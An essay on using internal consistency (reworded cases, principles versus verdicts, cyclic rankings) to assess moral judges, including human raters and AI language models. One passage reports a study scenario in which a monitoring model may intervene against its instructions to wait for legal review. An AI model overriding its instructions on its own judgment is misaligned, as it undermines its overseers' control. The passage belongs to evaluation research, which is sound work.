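# Internal consistency of moral judgments as a signal of moral competence

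## Judging a moral judge without an answer key

Moral judgments are verdicts about what people may, must or must not do. Hospitals ask ethics committees for them, research institutions ask review boards, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) ask paid raters, whose opinions help train and test the companies' systems. All of these people are judges in the loose sense that they give moral verdicts others may rely on. People who rely on a judge want to know how good the judge is, but many moral questions have no answer key, meaning no agreed set of correct answers to mark the judge against. One substitute is to check whether the judge's own answers fit together. If they do, the judge is consistent, whatever the content of the answers.

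*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous about a study of bias in moral judgment, describes a case in which Carl stands on a pier and sees a shark swimming toward five swimmers. He can prevent their deaths only by making loud noises, which will draw the shark toward him, and a fisherman is swimming in its path. The researchers worded the question about this case in two ways, one in terms of people saved and the other in terms of people killed. Suppose a rater reads the "saved" version and calls the noise permissible, then reads the "killed" version forty cases later and calls the noise wrong. The facts are the same in both versions, so one of the verdicts is presumably a mistake, but the inconsistency doesn't show which one.

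### The credentials problem

We can judge chess players by whether they win and forecasters by whether their predictions come true, without relying on internal consistency. Sarah McGrath, a philosopher at Princeton, gave similar examples in *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast. You can check a weather app by going outside, even if you know no meteorology, and you can judge a cobbler by whether the shoes are comfortable and last, even if you can't make a shoe. But Peter Singer, a utilitarian who thinks that what matters is suffering and how to reduce it, and Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, start from different theories and reach different verdicts. The only way to see which of them gets more cases right is to use one's own moral judgment, which is itself in question.

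McGrath thinks that moral questions have correct answers and that some people may well be better than others at finding them, but she sees a difficulty in identifying those people. In a 2008 paper, she wrote that there is no "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy" by which to tell who is getting things right. She added that long and careful study of moral questions has not brought philosophers to agree. *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (Sherman, 2014) quotes and disputes her paper.

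Philosophers call this the credentials problem: people who need a moral expert cannot verify the expert's advice. Pierson pointed out to McGrath that someone with a terrible sense of direction can still find out who has a good one, but someone with poor moral judgment will tend to pick advisers who share the same errors. In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) sets two conditions for being a moral expert. The expert must know significantly more moral truths than the ordinary person (the epistemic condition), and other people must have good grounds for trusting what the expert tells them (the testimonial condition). Someone could meet the first condition but not the second. Cholbi also explains why the usual comparison with science is weaker than it looks. Physicists can disagree about fundamental theory and remain experts because their theories agree with the same observations.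 In ethics, the counterpart of an observation is a verdict on a case, and people consult a moral expert when they are unsure of those verdicts.

Ordinary credentials do not help much in identifying a good moral judge. Singer proposed that moral experts are people who reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the major ethical theories, have the relevant facts and have time to think. McGrath replies that an undergraduate who paid attention in an introductory course would meet these criteria, while professors who meet all five still disagree widely, so some of them must be wrong. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it, but they differ on what that expertise consists in.

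Still, McGrath's claim that there is no independent check is qualified, since she calls the gap between ethics and weather forecasting a difference of degree. If I have often disagreed with a friend and later, after reflection, come to agree, I have some reason to trust the friend next time, though I am judging the friend by my own later opinions. Sherman makes the better point that one can have grounds to suspect a judge of error without knowing the right answer. Pressed by the philosopher Nathan King, McGrath conceded that the abolitionists had good reason to think money from the slave trade had skewed their opponents' moral judgment. To suspect this, they needed to know only that financial interests distort judgment elsewhere.

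Self-contradiction, like bias, is a warning sign. Sherman reads McGrath's earlier arguments as leaving no way to rank one person's bare moral intuitions above another's, except perhaps when one person's intuitions contradict each other. Consistency tests rely on that possible exception.

### Internal tests, reliability and validity

An internal test compares a judge's answers with one another, while an external test compares them with something else, such as an outcome, an answer key or the opinions of a panel. For example, asking the same rater about Carl with two different wordings is an internal test. Checking whether the rater agrees with most ethicists about Carl is an external test, and it assumes that the ethicists are worth agreeing with.

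Researchers mostly use external tests to evaluate the moral competence of AI systems. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the ethical competence of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It concluded that existing evaluations focus mainly on whether a model can match human judgments on carefully curated scenarios. Such a score can be no more reliable than those judgments, so we still need a way to tell whether the people who made them are competent moral judges.

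Psychologists who build tests distinguish reliability, which is getting the same result on repetition, from validity, which is measuring what one means to measure. A kitchen scale that always shows 100 grams too much is reliable but not valid. A scale that shows a different weight each time one weighs the same bag of flour is neither, and one can discover this without owning a correct scale. Internal tests of moral judgment can likewise expose a judge whose judgments are erratic, but not one who is consistently wrong.

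Philosophers commonly use "reliable" to mean "likely to be right". Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, discusses framing effects, in which a change in how the options are described alters people's choices without altering any relevant information. By "unreliable" she means tending to get things wrong. McGrath, too, calls a judge more reliable if they are more likely to get the answer right. But in the psychologists' sense, a judge could be entirely reliable and mistaken about every case.

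### Moral competence and moral performance

Moral competence is the ability to reach correct or well-founded moral verdicts for the relevant reasons, though not everyone defines it this way. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, but it tests language models for something closer to discernment: whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a situation, weights them, attaches moral reasons to them, combines them into a coherent judgment and recognizes when information is missing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating such models as human, defines it by judgment alone, as the capacity to identify and evaluate moral considerations and to produce judgments that suit the context. It also allows for a stronger sense, which requires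 motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and in which current models have no moral competence. *Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, which uses a test by the psychologist Georg Lind, makes consistency part of the definition.

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* that separates moral competence from moral performance. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) summarizes moral performance as producing morally acceptable outputs, and moral competence as the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. The idea comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who distinguished what a speaker knows of a language from how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. The two can differ, since a fluent speaker sometimes makes slips of the tongue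 and a tourist can recite a flawless sentence from a phrasebook without knowing the language.

A contradiction is a fact about performance, so it does not prove a lack of moral competence. The rater who wavered over Carl may have sound moral judgment but have been tired or misread the second screen. Conversely, Haas and colleagues worry that a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments, which they call the facsimile problem. Rewording a case is a fairly good way to catch a recited answer, since the recitation may depend on the wording. Haas and colleagues also point out that a language model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives in turn. It might reason respectably like Singer under one wording and like Korsgaard under another, and an internal test would record a contradiction.

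People who supervise AI now face this question in practice. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. If the raters' preferences shift with the wording of a case, the model can pick up some of that shift, and the developer has no answer key with which to find it. Supervisors also have to assess the models' own verdicts, which can depend on wording too. Libert and colleagues put nine leading models in simulated jobs that involved a moral dilemma. Rewording alone, with the stakes held fixed, changed how often a model took a given action by as much as 99 percentage points.

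### What a contradiction proves

Suppose the rater's test has 100 scenes like Carl's, each with two equivalent descriptions. She judges each of the 200 descriptions either "permissible" or "wrong". Assume each scene has exactly one right answer, the same under both descriptions. She contradicts herself on 18 scenes.

Each of those 18 pairs contains one right verdict and one wrong one, because there are only two possible verdicts and the two given differ. So at least 18 of the 200 verdicts, or 9 percent, are wrong, whichever verdict in each pair is right. In each of the other 82 pairs the verdicts match, so both are right or both are wrong. If all 82 pairs are right, the rater has made 18 errors in total. If all 82 are wrong, the rater has made 18 + 164 = 182 errors, or 91 percent.

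In general, let d be the share of pairs on which the judge contradicts herself, and k the share on which she is wrong both times. Her average error rate over all verdicts is

error rate = d/2 + k, where k lies somewhere between 0 and 1 − d,

and so the error rate is at least d/2 and at most 1 − d/2. The lower figure is the minimum error rate, the smallest share of wrong verdicts compatible with the contradictions the judge has produced. It is a piece of counting, not an estimate. It holds for the verdicts the judge actually gave, however few, and whatever caused the errors. It also survives a change of mind: a rater who thought again between the two screens, and improved, still gave one wrong verdict.

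If a judge never contradicts herself, her accuracy could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so the test establishes nothing about it. If she contradicts herself on every pair, her accuracy must be exactly 50 percent. Frequent contradictions can therefore rule out high accuracy, because a judge who is wrong at most 5 percent of the time contradicts herself on at most 10 percent of pairs, but the absence of contradictions can't rule out very low accuracy.

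The calculation needs the same person to answer both versions. Many framing experiments instead show each wording to a different group and compare averages. If 60 percent of one group and 45 percent of the other say "permissible", presumably at least 15 percent of people would have changed their verdict with the wording. The true share might be far higher, because people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong criticize earlier research for using such designs, which they argue cannot by themselves accurately estimate the size of framing effects or settle what the effects imply about the reliability of moral judgments.

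### Two judges with the same score

One would like a single figure for the error rate in place of a wide range, and an extra assumption seems to supply it. Suppose that the judge errs on any verdict with probability e, and that an error on one version of a scene makes an error on the other version neither more nor less likely. She contradicts herself when she is wrong on the first version and right on the second, which has probability e(1 − e), or right on the first and wrong on the second, which has the same probability. So

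d = 2e(1 − e).

Put in d = 0.18 and solve for e. The equation is quadratic and has two solutions, e = 0.1 and e = 0.9. In 100 pairs, the two judges would on average produce these results:

| | Judge wrong 10% of the time | Judge wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Right on both versions | 81 | 1 |
| Right on one, wrong on the other | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong on both versions | 1 | 81 |
| Pairs that match | 82 | 82 |

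The tester can observe only the second row and the last, which are the same for both judges. When a judge gets both versions wrong, the tester can't tell this apart from getting both right. This hardly matters for the good judge, who gets both wrong in one pair out of a hundred, but the bad judge does so in 81.

If you change every "permissible" in a set of answers to "wrong" and every "wrong" to "permissible", each pair that matched still matches and each pair that clashed still clashes. The reverse of a good judge therefore gets exactly the same consistency score as the good judge, and adding rewordings or repeating the test doesn't change this. An observer would probably notice that the reversed judge approves of murder for fun, but would do so by using their own moral judgment, so McGrath's difficulty returns.

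Researchers who study repeated choices have a standard way to drop the unwanted solution. *Individual true and error model* describes models in which a person has a true set of preferences at any given time and sometimes answers against them by mistake. The models limit the probability of a mistake to between 0 and 0.5, which excludes e = 0.9. This is reasonable for preferences, because "true" means what the person really prefers, and it would be strange for somebody to report the opposite of her own preference nine times out of ten. In the moral case, "true" means morally correct, and nothing guarantees that a judge errs less than half the time. Perhaps most people do, on most questions, but the consistency data provide no evidence for this. A set of cases whose answers nobody disputes would distinguish the two solutions, but it would be an external test, and it helps only if a judge who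 does well on the undisputed cases also does well on the disputed ones.

Independence is doubtful too. Slips of attention may well affect the two versions separately, but mistaken convictions affect both. A rater who thinks that animal suffering counts for nothing will be wrong about the factory farm in every wording (assuming it counts for something). Such errors come in pairs, so they produce no contradictions. If the errors on the two versions have a correlation of r, the formula becomes d = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the same 18 percent of contradictions fits a judge who is wrong about 24 percent of the time, not 10, or one who is wrong about 76 percent of the time. Since r cannot be estimated from the contradictions either, the 10 percent figure came mostly from assuming independence. The error rates may also differ between the two wordings. A rater who is never wrong about "saved"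 questions and wrong on 18 percent of "killed" questions has the same d, with an average error rate of 9 percent.

### When the counting fails

The limits on the error rate rest on weaker assumptions than these, but they do assume only two possible verdicts. If the rater may also answer "required", a contradictory pair can contain two errors, such as "permissible" and "wrong" about something Carl is obliged to do. The lower limit is still d/2, but the upper limit rises to 100 percent.

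Counting contradictory verdicts as errors assumes that moral questions have right answers, though these need not be objective. McGrath describes individual relativists, who hold that the truth of a moral claim depends on the speaker's own values. Even on that view, a rater who gives opposite verdicts on equivalent descriptions within an hour has misjudged one of them, unless her values changed in the meantime. The counting does fail if moral verdicts cannot be true or false.

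The minimum error rate also depends on the paired descriptions being equivalent and each question having one right answer. If up to a share q of the pairs fail either condition, the minimum drops from d/2 to (d − q)/2, or to zero if q is larger than d. With d = 0.18 and q = 0.10, it drops from 9 percent to 4 percent.

Cases in which both options are permissible are the most important source of conflicting answers where neither is a mistake, but this depends on how the question is worded. "Is it permissible for Carl to make the noise?" has one right answer, yes, even if it is equally permissible for him to keep quiet. "What should Carl do?", with a forced choice between noise and silence, has no single right answer, so a rater who picks noise once and silence the next time has made no mistake. On a test made up entirely of questions of the second kind, a judge could contradict herself on every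 pair and still have an error rate of zero.

Libert and colleagues test AI models on dilemmas in which more than one choice is defensible. In one scenario, the model monitors an industrial site and detects a chemical leak. Its instructions tell it to wait for legal review, but the evidence suggests that waiting will let the spill spread. The team penalize neither intervening nor waiting. They check whether the model's choice stays the same across five paraphrases, and whether it shifts in only one direction as the possible harm grows from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They also check that its choices are not close to an even split when it is given the same text repeatedly. A model that intervenes under one paraphrase and waits under another has made no provable moral error, but it lacks a policy that anyone could predict or hold it to. The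 team treat having such a policy as a minimum requirement before it makes sense to ask whether a system's values are good.

They make one exception. In some versions of the leak scenario, a manager gives permission to intervene, so everyone with a stake prefers the same option and every relevant authority permits it. If a model still waits, they count that as the wrong choice, and they describe this as their only normative commitment.

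## Agreement between stated principles and verdicts on cases

Rewording a case tests whether a person gives the same verdict on the same facts. Another test of internal consistency compares her verdicts with her principles, the general moral statements she accepts, such as "lying is wrong". Each principle implies verdicts on many cases. If she says that lying is always wrong and then approves of a doctor who lies to a patient, she has made a mistake somewhere.

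### How the test works

The tester asks the judge to state her principles before she sees any cases. Someone who will not see her verdicts then works out what each principle implies for each case in a set. The judge gives her verdicts, and the tester divides the number of conflicts by the number of cases for which the principles imply a verdict.

Suppose the rater offers one principle, "It is wrong to kill one person to save several." The tester uses four cases from *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (Cushman, Young and Hauser, 2006). In all four, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people on a track, and the five survive but another man dies.

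| Case | What happens | The principle implies | The rater's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | Frank pushes a man off a footbridge, and the man's body slows the boxcar | Wrong | Wrong |
| Evan | Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off the footbridge, and the man's body slows the boxcar | Wrong | Wrong |
| Dennis | Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar to a side track, and as a side effect the lever drops a man in front of it there | Wrong | Permissible |
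| Jeff | A man is about to drop in front of the boxcar; Jeff could prevent this with a lever but doesn't, and the man's body slows the boxcar | Nothing | Permissible |

The rater's verdict on Dennis contradicts her principle, which is one conflict in the three cases the principle covers. The principle is about killing, so it doesn't cover Jeff, who lets a man die. But she may think that someone who could save a man by pulling a lever, and chooses not to, has killed him. Then the principle covers all four cases and she has two conflicts. Her answers give a conflict rate of 33 or 50 percent depending on what she means by "kill", so the tester has to settle the meaning with her beforehand.

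When the rater's verdict conflicts with her stated principle, at least one of them is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. When she contradicts herself over Carl, one of her two verdicts must be wrong, so each contradiction raises the minimum error rate. Suppose instead that she breaks her own rule on 18 cases out of 100. If the rule is true, all 18 verdicts are wrong. But her only mistake may be accepting a rule that lacks an exception, and then all 18 verdicts could be right. The conflicts alone therefore put no minimum on her share of wrong verdicts.

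Agreement also needs to be compared with the level expected by chance. Suppose a principle classifies every case as wrong or permissible and marks 90 percent of the test cases as wrong. A rater who calls 90 percent of cases wrong for unrelated reasons will still agree with it on 82 percent of them, on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If the principle marks half the cases as wrong, the same rater will agree with it on only 50 percent, on average.

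### Principles that fit any verdicts

If the rater changes her principle to "It is usually wrong to kill one person to save several," her verdict on Dennis no longer conflicts with it. She could approve of Frank and Evan as well and still say that these cases were unusual. Only a representative sample of cases could refute a claim about what is usually wrong, and people who write moral dilemmas choose odd cases on purpose.

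She could instead add an exception, so that killing one to save several is wrong unless the death is a side effect. Philosophers take this principle seriously. They call it the doctrine of double effect, and it permits some harms as foreseen side effects that it forbids as means to an end. The exception removes her only conflict, but a suitable exception is always available. The four boxcar cases differ in three features: whether the person acts or fails to act, whether the death is a means or a side effect, and whether there is physical contact. Three yes-or-no features make eight kinds of case, though a failure to act that involves physical contact is hard to construct. A rule that labels each kind wrong or permissible can do so in 2⁸ = 256 ways. The rater's four verdicts settle the labels for four kinds and leave the other four open, so 2⁴ = 16 of the rules fit her verdicts perfectly.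 Any other combination of verdicts would also have had 16 rules that fit. If she may choose her principle after giving her verdicts, a perfect fit is guaranteed, so it is not evidence of moral competence.

The remedy is to have the judge commit to her principles, including their exceptions, and then test them on cases she has not seen. The 16 rules agree about the first four kinds of case and disagree about the other four, so a judge who commits to one rule has made four predictions about her own verdicts. If her verdicts were in effect coin tosses, she would match all four predictions one time in 16, and with 20 new cases she would match all 20 about one time in a million. The tester should also report how many of the new cases the principles cover, because a judge can avoid conflicts by stating principles so narrow that they rarely apply.

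### Reflective equilibrium

Many moral philosophers think people ought to reason about ethics by changing their minds when their principles and verdicts conflict, so fixing the principles in advance may seem to penalize good reasoning. Nelson Goodman described this procedure for rules of logic in the 1950s, saying that we give up a rule if it licenses an inference we can't accept, and an inference if it breaks a rule we won't amend. John Rawls applied the idea to justice in 1971 and named it reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is now the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

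Reflective equilibrium begins with considered judgments, by which Rawls meant verdicts a person gives when reasonably well informed, not frightened or upset, and with nothing to gain from the answer. The person then looks for principles that would account for these verdicts, and may revise either the principles or the verdicts where they conflict. Edward (2023), in *Reflective equilibrium in political philosophy and its critics*, gives a rough rule for choosing which to revise. If the principles conflict with most of the considered judgments, the principles must change, but if they conflict with only a few, the person may abandon those judgments instead. Principles and verdicts are in equilibrium when they agree.

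In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person fits principles to the verdicts she started with and smooths out a few irregularities. Rawls preferred a wide version, in which she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. He doubted that anyone could complete this. Norman Daniels, who developed the wide version, worried that a principle might match a person's verdicts by accident, as a scientific generalization can match the observations made so far without being a law. He wanted the background theories to rest partly on something other than the verdicts the principle already fits. Michael DePaul replied that considering enough cases could weed out accidental matches, which is close to testing principles on unseen cases.

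Our rater can resolve her conflict over Dennis by keeping the principle and deciding that he does wrong, or by keeping the verdict and adding the exception for side effects. Neither revision counts against her, and refusing to revise anything would be worse. Once she has revised, her principles and verdicts will agree on these four cases, so the tester needs new ones. Suppose that she starts with conflicts on 30 percent of cases, and that after each round she amends her principles and faces a fresh set. If the rate falls to 20 percent and then to 8, she is finding principles that describe her own judgments, but if it stays at 30, her amendments are only fixing the cases that prompted them.

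A falling rate would still not show that she is approaching the right principles. The same person may be able to reach more than one equilibrium, and Rawls accepted that the course of a person's reflection could affect which principles they settle on. Even professional ethicists endorse different principles depending on the order in which they have seen the cases. The method also allows people to start from terrible considered judgments, and some may still hold them at the end.

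### Whether principles produce the verdicts

If a rater's principles guide her verdicts, agreement between the two is some evidence that she applies what she believes. If she makes up principles to suit verdicts she has already reached, the agreement is much weaker evidence. And if she judges by rules she can't put into words, her verdicts may conflict with her stated principles even though they are consistent with one another.

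Cushman and colleagues looked for rules of this last kind. They recruited participants through a website and asked them to rate how permissible an act or omission was in 32 scenarios, from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). Most of the scenarios formed 18 pairs that differed in only one respect. Evan's case, for example, differs from Jeff's in whether the person acts or fails to act, from Dennis's in whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and from Frank's in whether there is physical contact. Among the 332 people in the analysis, the average rating differed in the expected direction in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. People judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions, harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, and harm with contact more harshly than harm without it.

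The researchers then showed people pairs of cases for which their own ratings fit one of these rules and asked them to explain the ratings. They coded 526 explanations and called one sufficient if it named a difference between the cases that could account for the ratings. The share of sufficient explanations was 81 percent for acts and omissions, 60 percent for physical contact, and 32 percent for means and side effects. In 22 percent of explanations of the means cases, people said they did not know how to justify their answers, and in 17 percent they denied that the two cases differed morally, although they had just rated them differently. Some people identified physical contact as the difference but rejected it as a justification. One wrote, "I guess I was fooled by the line-pulling seeming more passive". *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues,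 2007) also reported a gap between verdicts and explanations, in a web study of the doctrine of double effect.

These averages over many people do not show that each person followed each rule. On the boxcar pair that isolates means from side effects, the average gap was half a point, with a standard deviation of 1.68, so many people must have shown no gap or the opposite one. The explanations also cannot establish that anyone reasoned from a rule at the time, since people may have worked it out when asked, as Cushman and colleagues acknowledge. The results are still a reason for caution about our rater's conflict over Dennis. She may have been distinguishing means from side effects all along and stated her principle badly. In that case the tester has found a flaw in how she describes her own judgments, which matters if other people will rely on her explanations but may matter less if they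 will rely only on her verdicts.

The opposite worry is that people choose principles to suit their verdicts. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, gave 88 students a story about someone throwing a man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. In one version the victim was Tyrone Payton and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other he was Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The researchers expected readers to take Tyrone to be black and Chip to be white. The students rated the act and general statements, such as that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people. More liberal students endorsed the sacrifice and the reasoning behind it more strongly when the victim was Chip. More conservative students showed no reliable difference. Yet in a separate survey of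 238 students, 87 percent said that a victim's race was irrelevant to such decisions.

Conservatives did much the same in another of the experiments, in which 144 students read about a military attack that would foreseeably kill civilians. The more conservative students were more willing to accept these deaths for the greater good when Americans attacked and the victims were Iraqi than when Iraqi insurgents attacked and the victims were American. Liberals showed no reliable difference. The researchers also tried to induce the bias by having 92 students unscramble sentences containing either patriotic or multicultural words before reading the story. Patriotic words made students more willing to accept Iraqi deaths, but the result only just reached significance (p = .05), so I would put little weight on it.

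The experiment most relevant to consistency testing had only 38 participants. Uhlmann and colleagues gave each student two trolley stories in turn, one with Tyrone as the victim and one with Chip, and the answers to the two correlated at .98, where 1 would be a perfect match. Twenty-four students gave exactly the same ratings both times. Asked directly, every one of them said that race should not be a factor. A test of internal consistency would have given this group a nearly perfect score. But the liberal students' support for the sacrifice still depended on which victim they read about first. Those who began with Tyrone rejected it for both men, and those who began with Chip were more favorable to it for both. The first victim's race had influenced which principle they chose, though they all considered race irrelevant, and they then applied that principle consistently to the second victim.

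The sample is small, and the effect of the first story was only borderline significant. The students also answered the second story minutes after the first, so they may have been trying to look consistent. The researchers combined the ratings of the act and the general statements into one score, so we can't tell how much of the bias lay in the principles. Still, a tester who asks for a principle just after a verdict risks measuring how well people remember the verdict they just gave.

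Lombrozo (2009), in *The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment*, came closer to testing directly whether people's verdicts on cases agree with their stated principles. She asked 336 people, mostly Berkeley undergraduates, about lying, stealing, murder, torture, assassination and forced sterilization. They said whether each act is never permissible, permissible if it does more good than harm, or obligatory if it does more good than harm. She scored these answers 0, 1 and 2 and averaged them. A high score indicates a more consequentialist outlook, on which an act's results determine whether it is right, and a low score a more deontological one, on which some acts are wrong whatever their results. The participants also rated how permissible it is to divert a trolley onto one person to save five, and to push a large man in front of a trolley to save five.

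People with more consequentialist principles found both acts more permissible, but the relationship was weak. Among people who rated just one of the cases, the correlation between principles and verdicts was .22 for diverting the train and .17 for pushing the man, and the second was not statistically significant. Among those who read both cases before rating either, the correlations were .36 and .25. Even at .36, principles accounted for only about 13 percent of the variation in verdicts. A strict consequentialist should rate the two acts the same, since each costs one life and saves five, but only 38 percent of the more consequentialist group did so, compared with 26 percent of the others. That difference could be due to chance.

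The other 62 percent did not necessarily contradict themselves. Lombrozo put people in the consequentialist group if they scored at least .5 out of 2, which someone could do even while calling three of the six acts absolutely forbidden. Most people held a mixture of views, and her questions measured a leaning more than a principle. Noise in the questionnaire would also weaken the correlations. One of her findings suggests that principles have some influence. Among the more consequentialist people, those who saw the two cases side by side rated them more similarly than those who saw only one. Seeing both made no difference to the more deontological group. If comparing cases only made people more reflective, both groups' ratings would probably have shifted. Lombrozo concludes that commitments partly shape verdicts, though she allows that a common cause, such as how far someone relies on emotion,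 could explain both.

Whatever the direction of influence, the test works only if people know which principles they hold. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Half rated general principles and half rated statements about current issues in Swedish politics. The survey was on a trick clipboard, so that when participants turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a slip of paper had come off and exposed reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now found their mark beside the claim that it should be permitted to.

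Participants detected fewer than half of the reversals, even when the researchers counted anyone who claimed afterwards to have noticed something odd. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of their two reversals. Three people read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings, and they unanimously judged that 53 percent of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with strong opinions on a statement noticed more often, but 31 percent of reversals went undetected even when the original rating was at the very end of the scale. Participants noticed reversals of general principles no more often than reversals of political issues. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that other researchers have found the same blindness to switched choices in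 a variety of domains.

Some participants may have trusted the answer they saw marked on the form over their memory, and then defended what they thought they had said. Several of the statements were also abstract enough that a thoughtful person could argue either side. Hall and colleagues warn against concluding that people have no real moral attitudes, and they suggest that some flexibility on hard questions may be a virtue. But an articulate defence of a principle is evidently poor evidence that the speaker held it five minutes earlier. A tester would do better to elicit each principle twice, in different words and some time apart, before counting any verdict as conflicting with it.

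### Judges without principles

Jonathan Dancy, a moral particularist, rejects the assumption that a good judge needs principles. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, he argues that rational moral thought does not depend on moral principles, even if some exist, and that they are "at best crutches" for people who lack moral sensitivity. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, one motive for the view is that brilliant philosophers have long searched for principles that capture morality and have never found any that win wide agreement.

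Dancy's main argument is holism about reasons. PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism* summarizes this as the view that a reason for something in one case may be no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. For example, the fact that an act would give someone pleasure normally counts in its favor, but a torturer's pleasure seems to make the act worse. If all reasons behave like this, a judge who noticed everything relevant in each case could give perfect verdicts that followed no statable rule. If pressed to state principles, she would do badly on a test of whether principles match verdicts, while a mediocre judge who mechanically applied a crude rule would get full marks.

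Less radical views allow more tests of whether verdicts agree with principles. W. D. Ross, a British philosopher of the early twentieth century, thought that there are general duties, such as keeping promises, but no useful exceptionless principles about what to do when they conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* therefore describes him as a generalist about these "prima facie" duties and a particularist about one's duty overall. A single verdict can't contradict a principle of Ross's kind, since some other duty may have outweighed the one it states, but verdicts on a pair of cases can. If breaking a promise always counts against an act, then of two acts that are otherwise alike, the one that breaks a promise can't be better. Cushman and colleagues built their pairs this way. In *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity and Holton (2002)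 discuss an intermediate position, on which some considerations count for an act in some cases and against it in others, while other considerations always count the same way. On that view, the tester could still use pairs, but only for the constant considerations.

A thoroughgoing particularist can also reject the paired test by saying that the promise mattered in one setting and not in another. Critics reply that a rational judge must treat like cases alike. Dancy can agree, because he thinks cases are seldom alike. The critics' reply is stronger when it concerns a particular feature. A judge who gives different verdicts on Tyrone and Chip must either cite the difference in race as a reason or admit a mistake, and every student Uhlmann and colleagues asked had ruled out citing race. The researchers had considered whether their participants might be "naïve particularists", happy to apply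 different rules to different victims, but the students' answers were evidence against this.

Reflective equilibrium can also do without principles. The Stanford entry on the method notes that the index to one of Rawls's later books defines it as agreement among judgments "at all levels of generality", which would let a particularist reach equilibrium by making verdicts on cases consistent with one another. So I think the objection shows that the principle-and-verdict test should not be used on everyone. A judge who claims no principles has not failed the test, because she has stated nothing to compare her verdicts with. A judge whose verdicts keep contradicting a principle she has announced has at least misdescribed how she judges, whether or not good judges need principles. Particularism also doesn't justify changing a verdict when only the wording of a case has changed, since both versions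 contain the same reasons.

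## Transitive rankings and consistent trade-offs

A judge who claims no principles can still say which of two options is morally better, and her comparisons can contradict one another. Most philosophers hold that "morally better than" is transitive: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A judge who ranks A above B, B above C and C above A has produced a cycle, and no ranking of the three options fits all her verdicts. The tester has to ask for comparisons to find a cycle, because ratings from 1 to 10 always produce a consistent ranking, although people sometimes rate one option higher and then choose the other.

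### Counting cycles

Suppose a charity can afford one of four projects, and our rater compares them two at a time, which takes six comparisons.

| Project | The rater ranks it above | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| Save one person's life | Migraines, museum tickets | 2 |
| Restore the sight of 20 people | Saving a life, museum tickets | 2 |
| Cure 1,000 people of migraines | Restoring sight, museum tickets | 2 |
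| Give 5,000 people museum tickets | Nothing | 0 |

Her verdicts on the first three projects form a cycle. The statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith called a cycle of three a circular triad. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) points out that if a judge has compared every pair, any longer cycle contains a circular triad. Such a judge therefore has no cycles if she has no circular triads.

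The number of circular triads follows from the wins alone. With n options, where option i has aᵢ wins, it is

T = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½ Σ aᵢ².

For the rater, the first term is 4 × 3 × 7/12 = 7. Half the sum of her squared win counts is (4 + 4 + 4 + 0)/2 = 6, so T = 7 − 6 = 1. The formula works because every triad without a cycle has exactly one option that beats the other two. An option with *a* wins does this in *a*(*a* − 1)/2 triads. Four options make four triads, and each of the three projects with two wins beats both other options in one of them, which leaves one circular triad.

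The largest possible number of circular triads among n options is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even, so the maximum for four options is two. Kendall's coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the judge's circular triads to this maximum. The rater, with one circular triad, scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

A judge who flipped a coin for every comparison would also get half marks on average. Three flips can come out in eight ways, two of which are cycles, so on average a quarter of a coin-flipper's triads are circular. Four options contain four triads, so a coin-flipper averages one circular triad, the same number as the rater. A coin-flipper would also produce a perfect ranking of four options 37.5 percent of the time (24 of the 64 possible patterns). With seven options, and so 21 comparisons, the chance falls to about 0.24 percent. A tester therefore needs at least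 six or seven options before a perfect score means much.

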